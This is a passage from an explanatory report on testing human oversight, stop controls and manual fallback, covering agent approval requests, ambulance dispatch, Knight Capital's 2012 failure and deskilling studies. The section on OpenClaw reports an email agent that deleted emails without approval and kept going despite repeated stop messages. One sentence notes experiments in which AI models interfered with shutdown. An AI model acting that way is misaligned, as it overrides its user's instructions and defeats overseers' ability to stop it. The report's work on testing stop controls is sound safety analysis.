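All the earlier requests are harmless. Answering 100 of them takes longer than answering 10, so the company slows the replay for groups A and C to make everyone reach the dangerous request after 40 minutes. Otherwise, tiredness from a longer session could look like an effect of the requests.

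Each participant faces one dangerous request, because a second would no longer be a surprise. Additional participants in each condition receive a safe request of the same form, for a script that deletes only temporary files. Refusing it counts as a false alarm. The company records whether people opened the script, what they decided and how long they took. It asks about their confidence only at the end, since an earlier question could alert them.

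The pattern of results would suggest different remedies. These detection rates are hypothetical:

| Silent error, 10 then 100 requests | Visible error, 10 then 100 requests | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, then 20% | 90%, then 85% | People investigate less but still read warnings | Show effects and send fewer requests |
| 40%, then 20% | 90%, then 45% | People have stopped reading requests | Send fewer requests, because clearer wording won't be enough |
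| 10%, then 10% | 90%, then 90% | People can't recognise the danger from the script | Show effects, because sending fewer requests won't help |

If the first row were true, the company would need about 80 people in each of groups A and B for an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 40% to 20%. To show that extra requests do more harm when the error is silent, it would need about 215 people in each of the four groups, or 860 in all, plus those who receive the safe twin.

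Two more groups could test oversight by exception. They would receive no requests, only a running log of the agent's actions and a button to interrupt it. The log would state the script's effects for only one of the groups. The company would count how many people in each group interrupted the agent before the script deleted the data. The button should work instantly, so that a failure reflects the person and not the stop control. The company could also run both versions of the dangerous request through its automated reviewer. If the reviewer blocked the visible version but approved the silent one, and most people missed the silent one too, that error would go uncaught even if people received fewer requests.

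## Testing the stop control and the return to manual work

In the agent experiment proposed above, the interrupt button works instantly, so any failure is the person's. In real use, the button may fail too. Even a working button only halts the system. After the system stops or fails, people have to do the work without it, which is called manual fallback. A tester should therefore check separately whether the stop command arrives, whether the system halts in a safe state, and whether people can then manage without it.

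### From the button to the manual queue

The ambulance service claimed that a dispatcher's stop command would end automatic dispatch within 10 seconds and move every waiting call to a manual queue. It claimed this would work in at least 99% of attempts, even over a slow network. The service can test this on a replica of its dispatch system, using recorded calls.

| Condition | Does the command arrive? | Does the system halt safely? | Can dispatchers do the work? |
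|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | Replay the busiest hour at twice the volume and time the command's journey to each server | Count the ambulances that the software sends after the stop | Give a normal night shift the whole queue, with new calls still arriving |
| Lost connection | Cut the link before the dispatcher presses the button and, in another trial, just after | Check whether the software stops by itself, and whether it restarts when the link returns | Take away every map, screen and phone list that uses the same network |
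| Partial failure | Block the command to one server | Check whether the screen reports a stop while that server is still dispatching | Leave some records out of date and see whether dispatchers notice |

Under heavy load, the stop command may have to wait behind everything else the software is processing. If 600 messages are waiting and a server handles 20 a second, the command takes 30 seconds to reach the front. A separate channel for stop commands should remove this delay, and the replay will show whether it does.

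When the connection is lost, the software can't receive a command, so it has to stop itself. For example, the control room could send it a signal every second, and the software could end automatic dispatch after ten seconds without one. The tester should cut the link for five seconds as well as for five minutes, because a system that halts at every brief dropout would create needless manual work.

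Partial failure is dangerous because the stop can appear to have worked. If seven of eight servers halt, the dispatcher may see fewer ambulances leaving and assume that those were dispatched before the stop. The screen should confirm a stop only after all eight servers report that they have halted.

To check that the stop leaves the system in a safe state, the tester can number 200 calls and account for each one afterward. Every call should have either an ambulance on the way or a place in the manual queue. A call with neither is lost, and a call with both may get two ambulances. The tester should then reconnect the blocked server to see whether it starts dispatching calls that people have already handled.

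Supporting the 99% claim takes 299 attempts without a failure. That would be impractical with human participants, but a script can press the button hundreds of times overnight. Pressing it 299 times in identical conditions would mostly repeat a single trial, so the script should vary the load, the moment of the stop and the server that fails. The service should also occasionally stop the live system during a quiet hour, with extra dispatchers on duty, because the live system may include an old server that nobody copied into the replica.

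### The stop messages to OpenClaw

Summer Yue's email agent shows why a tester should time each stage of a stop. Yue sent it three orders, which Willison reproduces, beginning with "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile the agent kept issuing commands, one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone, and it stopped only when Yue terminated the program on the host computer. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, whereas the AI Incident Database describes only an attempt.

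The cause is only partly clear. Yue says compaction erased her instruction to wait for approval. But she had also deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she may have missed something and hadn't figured that part out.

A lost instruction could explain why the agent began deleting without approval, but not why later messages failed to stop it. The messages may have waited until the agent finished its current task, or the model may have received them and carried on. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports a third possibility from readers, who told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If they were right, her longer messages might have reached the model as ordinary text without triggering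 that response. No published investigation establishes which explanation is correct.

A tester could distinguish these explanations by starting a long deletion job on dummy emails and sending different stop messages, including the single word and a full sentence. She would record when each message reached the host computer, when it reached the model, and when the last deletion ran. In a separate trial, she should end the program from outside, without involving the model. In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason for a stop control that doesn't need the model's cooperation.

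### How much a system does before it stops

The system keeps acting while a person notices the fault and responds. Suppose an agent that should be archiving customer records starts deleting them at ten a second. Its supervisor takes 60 seconds to detect the problem and 20 to decide what to do. Her command takes 5 seconds to arrive, and the agent takes another 5 to halt.

actions before the halt = actions per second × (detection + decision + transmission + halting)

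10 × (60 + 20 + 5 + 5) = 900

Whether 900 deletions are acceptable depends on how soon they become permanent. If the company can restore any record for 24 hours, the supervisor has plenty of time. If deletions become permanent after two minutes, she has 30 seconds to spare, and a busy shift that doubles her detection time will add more than that. If the agent is sending emails instead, none can be undone once sent, so stopping the agent can only limit how many go out.

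Suppose the company decides that it can tolerate at most 100 wrong actions. It could consider several changes:

| Change | Time until the halt | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 seconds | 900 |
| Instant transmission and halting | 80 seconds | 800 |
| An alert that cuts detection to 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 400 |
| A limit of one action a second | 90 seconds | 90 |
| An automatic pause after 100 deletions | 10 seconds | 100 |

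Even a perfect stop button would leave the company far above its limit. The two changes that meet the limit, a speed cap and frequent pauses, restrict what the agent can do before anybody notices a problem. However, the speed cap makes legitimate work ten times slower, and people may get used to clicking "continue" at each pause without looking.

The tester should measure the whole response in every trial, because an average can hide a long delay. If nine responses take 60 seconds and the tenth takes six minutes, the average is 90 seconds, but the system can make 3,600 deletions during the slowest response.

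### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how SMARS failed. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

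In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the SMARS servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the server the technician missed. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted those shares, and it had never retested the function.

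On August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened at 9:30 am. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, the eighth server sent orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

When the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw unexpected shares building up in one account. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares came from. Their main monitoring tool gave no alerts, didn't show the limits on each account, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for an incident like this, so it relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while SMARS continued to trade.

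In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which seems a natural response to trouble on the first day of a new program. Those servers also still contained Power Peg, and without the new code, incoming orders activated it there as well. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

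A somewhat faster human response would not have limited this damage. Knight made about 1,500 trades a second on average, so more than 130,000 would still have gone through before a response at 90 seconds. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing linked it to a control that could block orders. At Knight's average rate of accumulating shares, an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered after about one second.

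The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Staff could have disconnected SMARS without knowing why it was malfunctioning, but every attempted repair depended on knowing the cause. A firm can test this in a replica of its system by staging a fault that a recent update appears to have caused, but that removing the update would make worse. The team passes if it disconnects the system within a set time, whether or not it finds the cause. Some trials should instead contain a harmless burst of trading, to measure how often the team would disconnect a healthy system.

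Knight's own reviews would not have caught the problem. When Knight assessed its controls in 2011, it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

### Annual tests of a kill function

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function to cancel their outstanding orders (Article 12). It also requires them to carry out a self-assessment and validation every year (Article 9).

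As part of that assessment, Article 10 requires the firm to stress-test its trading systems and the procedures and controls in Articles 12 to 18, to check that they can withstand increased order flows or market stresses. The kill function is one of those controls, so testing it only in quiet conditions would not meet the requirement. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but it doesn't require an annual test of that control under load.

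The trading rules leave the firm to design a test that suits its business. A thorough test would replay a very busy day, activate the kill function at the peak, and count the orders that remain open and any new ones sent afterwards. A faulty router that stays connected can replace the cancelled orders within seconds.

A kill function also can't reverse completed trades. When Knight stopped, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. A firm's definition of a safe state should therefore include who will deal with unwanted positions, and the test should continue until they have done so.

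### Whether people keep the skills they need

When a system stops, the people who take over may be worse at the work than they used to be. The best-known medical evidence is the colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan cite, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. Doctors then used the tool on some days and not on others.

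The researchers compared two sets of colonoscopies done without AI: 795 from the three months before the tool was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload might be responsible. But Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed appointments for patients on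 waiting lists. Doctors' workload may therefore have risen less than the number of colonoscopies did, but they were probably seeing different patients.

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Other results make it less certain that lost skill was the cause. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%, although after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancerous, hardly changed. The study also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were making less effort.

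The journal published several replies. One, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), has the same title as the study. They argue that doctors who use AI may move their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this shift is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

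A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before and during their use of AI, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% afterwards, but the trial was too small to rule out a fall to about 23%. Among the seven less experienced doctors, ordinary learning over the two years could have hidden a loss.

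The two studies also tested doctors at different stages. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors on days without AI while they were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI was gone, and suggest that any loss may be temporary. An outage is more like the situation in Budzyń's Polish study, because it interrupts people who use the system regularly. A hospital that wants to know how staff will cope on the first day of an outage should test them before they get used to working without AI.

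Some skills may fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off. Even so, the group's ability to read instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact.

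The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. The researchers had also secretly disabled the warnings for failed instruments, and pilots had difficulty recognising the failures unaided. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

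The experiment didn't test the pilots before they started using automation, so it doesn't prove that automation caused the weakness. It does show that a test of manual fallback should include planning and diagnosis. A dispatcher may remember how to send an ambulance by hand but no longer know which crews are free and where they are.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that rules should require people to practise regularly without AI and to show that they can override it. The advice is sensible, but none of the three studies tested how much practice prevents a decline. An organisation could test this by giving half its staff a monthly session without the system and comparing the two groups after six months.

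### What hospital downtime drills leave out

Hospitals practise working without their computers, but a successful drill may not show that they could get through a normal day. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a drill at a South Korean hospital that simulated the loss of its patient records and ordering systems. Sixty staff guided seven simulated patients from registration to payment, completing all seven cases in 25 to 47 minutes each with no billing errors.

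The drill covered 0.2% of the hospital's typical daily load of about 3,500 outpatient visits, with more than eight staff for each patient. Staff had received training beforehand and sat together in one computer room, and the scenario left the network and internal messaging working. The drill, a trial of a training platform, exposed faults in the emergency prescription system, but it couldn't show how long the queue at the pharmacy would be.

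A real shutdown can be just as undemanding. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned 90-minute shutdown at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. It began at 2 am, and staff knew about it in advance. They issued only 22 prescriptions through the emergency system, each of which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds. On average, fewer than five were therefore in progress at once, so the shutdown provides little evidence of how well the emergency system would work on a weekday morning.

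Unplanned outages are messier. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019), in an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, report an eight-hour failure in a London intensive care unit. The unit's plan had separate solutions for a broken server and a complete loss of the network. The actual network loss was patchy, so staff took longer to work out which kind of failure they had. A drill should include a failure like this, in which some computers still work and staff have to decide whether to switch to paper.

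Drills also need unannounced failures, because staff who are excellent at working on paper can't help if they don't realise they should stop trusting the screen. Bae and colleagues cite a German exercise in which 20 intensive care nurses looked after actors playing patients while a simulated cyberattack altered the monitors. Only about 60% of participants recognised that something was wrong with the equipment.

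The fallback may depend on the system that failed. *When all computers shut down*, an account of a cyberattack on a hospital, reports that staff lost the email and contact lists stored on the hospital's computers. Its checklist recommends keeping sets of blank paper records in every department. During a drill, the tester should remove access to everything the real failure would disable, including the electronic copy of the emergency plan.

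### Testing the whole shift

A team can consist entirely of skilled people and still be too small. Suppose the ambulance service's lone night dispatcher supervises 20 calls an hour with the software but needs six minutes to handle each call by hand. She can then deal with only ten an hour. When she stops the software, 15 calls are already waiting, and by the time colleagues can arrive half an hour later, there are 20. The number of colleagues who come determines what happens over the next two hours:

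| Dispatchers after the first half hour | Calls handled each hour | Calls waiting two hours later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 |

With two dispatchers, the service keeps up with new calls but never clears the backlog. In practice calls arrive in bunches and some take longer than others, so the queue would probably grow. The service needs at least three dispatchers, however good they are.

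The drill should start with a realistic backlog and last until the queue is clearly shrinking or clearly out of control. If the lone dispatcher started with an empty queue and worked by hand for 20 minutes, only three or four calls would be waiting at the end, and the drill would look like a success.

The service can measure individual skill and capacity in two stages. First, each dispatcher ranks recorded calls without the software or time pressure. Then a whole shift handles a replay of a busy night, with as many staff as would really be available. The tester records how many rankings are correct, how long the most urgent patients wait and how many calls the team completes each hour. If dispatchers rank calls well alone but make mistakes in the replay, the service probably needs more staff or a simpler procedure. If they do badly in both, they need training first.

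To check whether extra staff could come in, the service should telephone its off-duty dispatchers without warning, using a contact list that doesn't depend on the failed network, and record how many could arrive within half an hour. It should include recent recruits in the replay, since some of them may never have worked without the software.

Neighbouring services may not be able to help either. Bae and colleagues cite a 20-year analysis of 39 computer failures that disrupted emergency care in Dutch hospitals. Every one forced an emergency department to close, and 44% affected several hospital sites at once. San Francisco's power cut likewise stranded many Waymo vehicles at the same time. If the ambulance service plans to divert calls to a neighbour that uses the same software, it should test what happens when the software fails at both services at once.

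The drill should also cover the return to automatic operation. Dispatchers have to enter the calls they handled on paper before the software restarts, or it may send a second ambulance to the same patient. A drill can also cause an accident. In 2011, after a weekend disaster recovery test, one of Knight Capital's trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.
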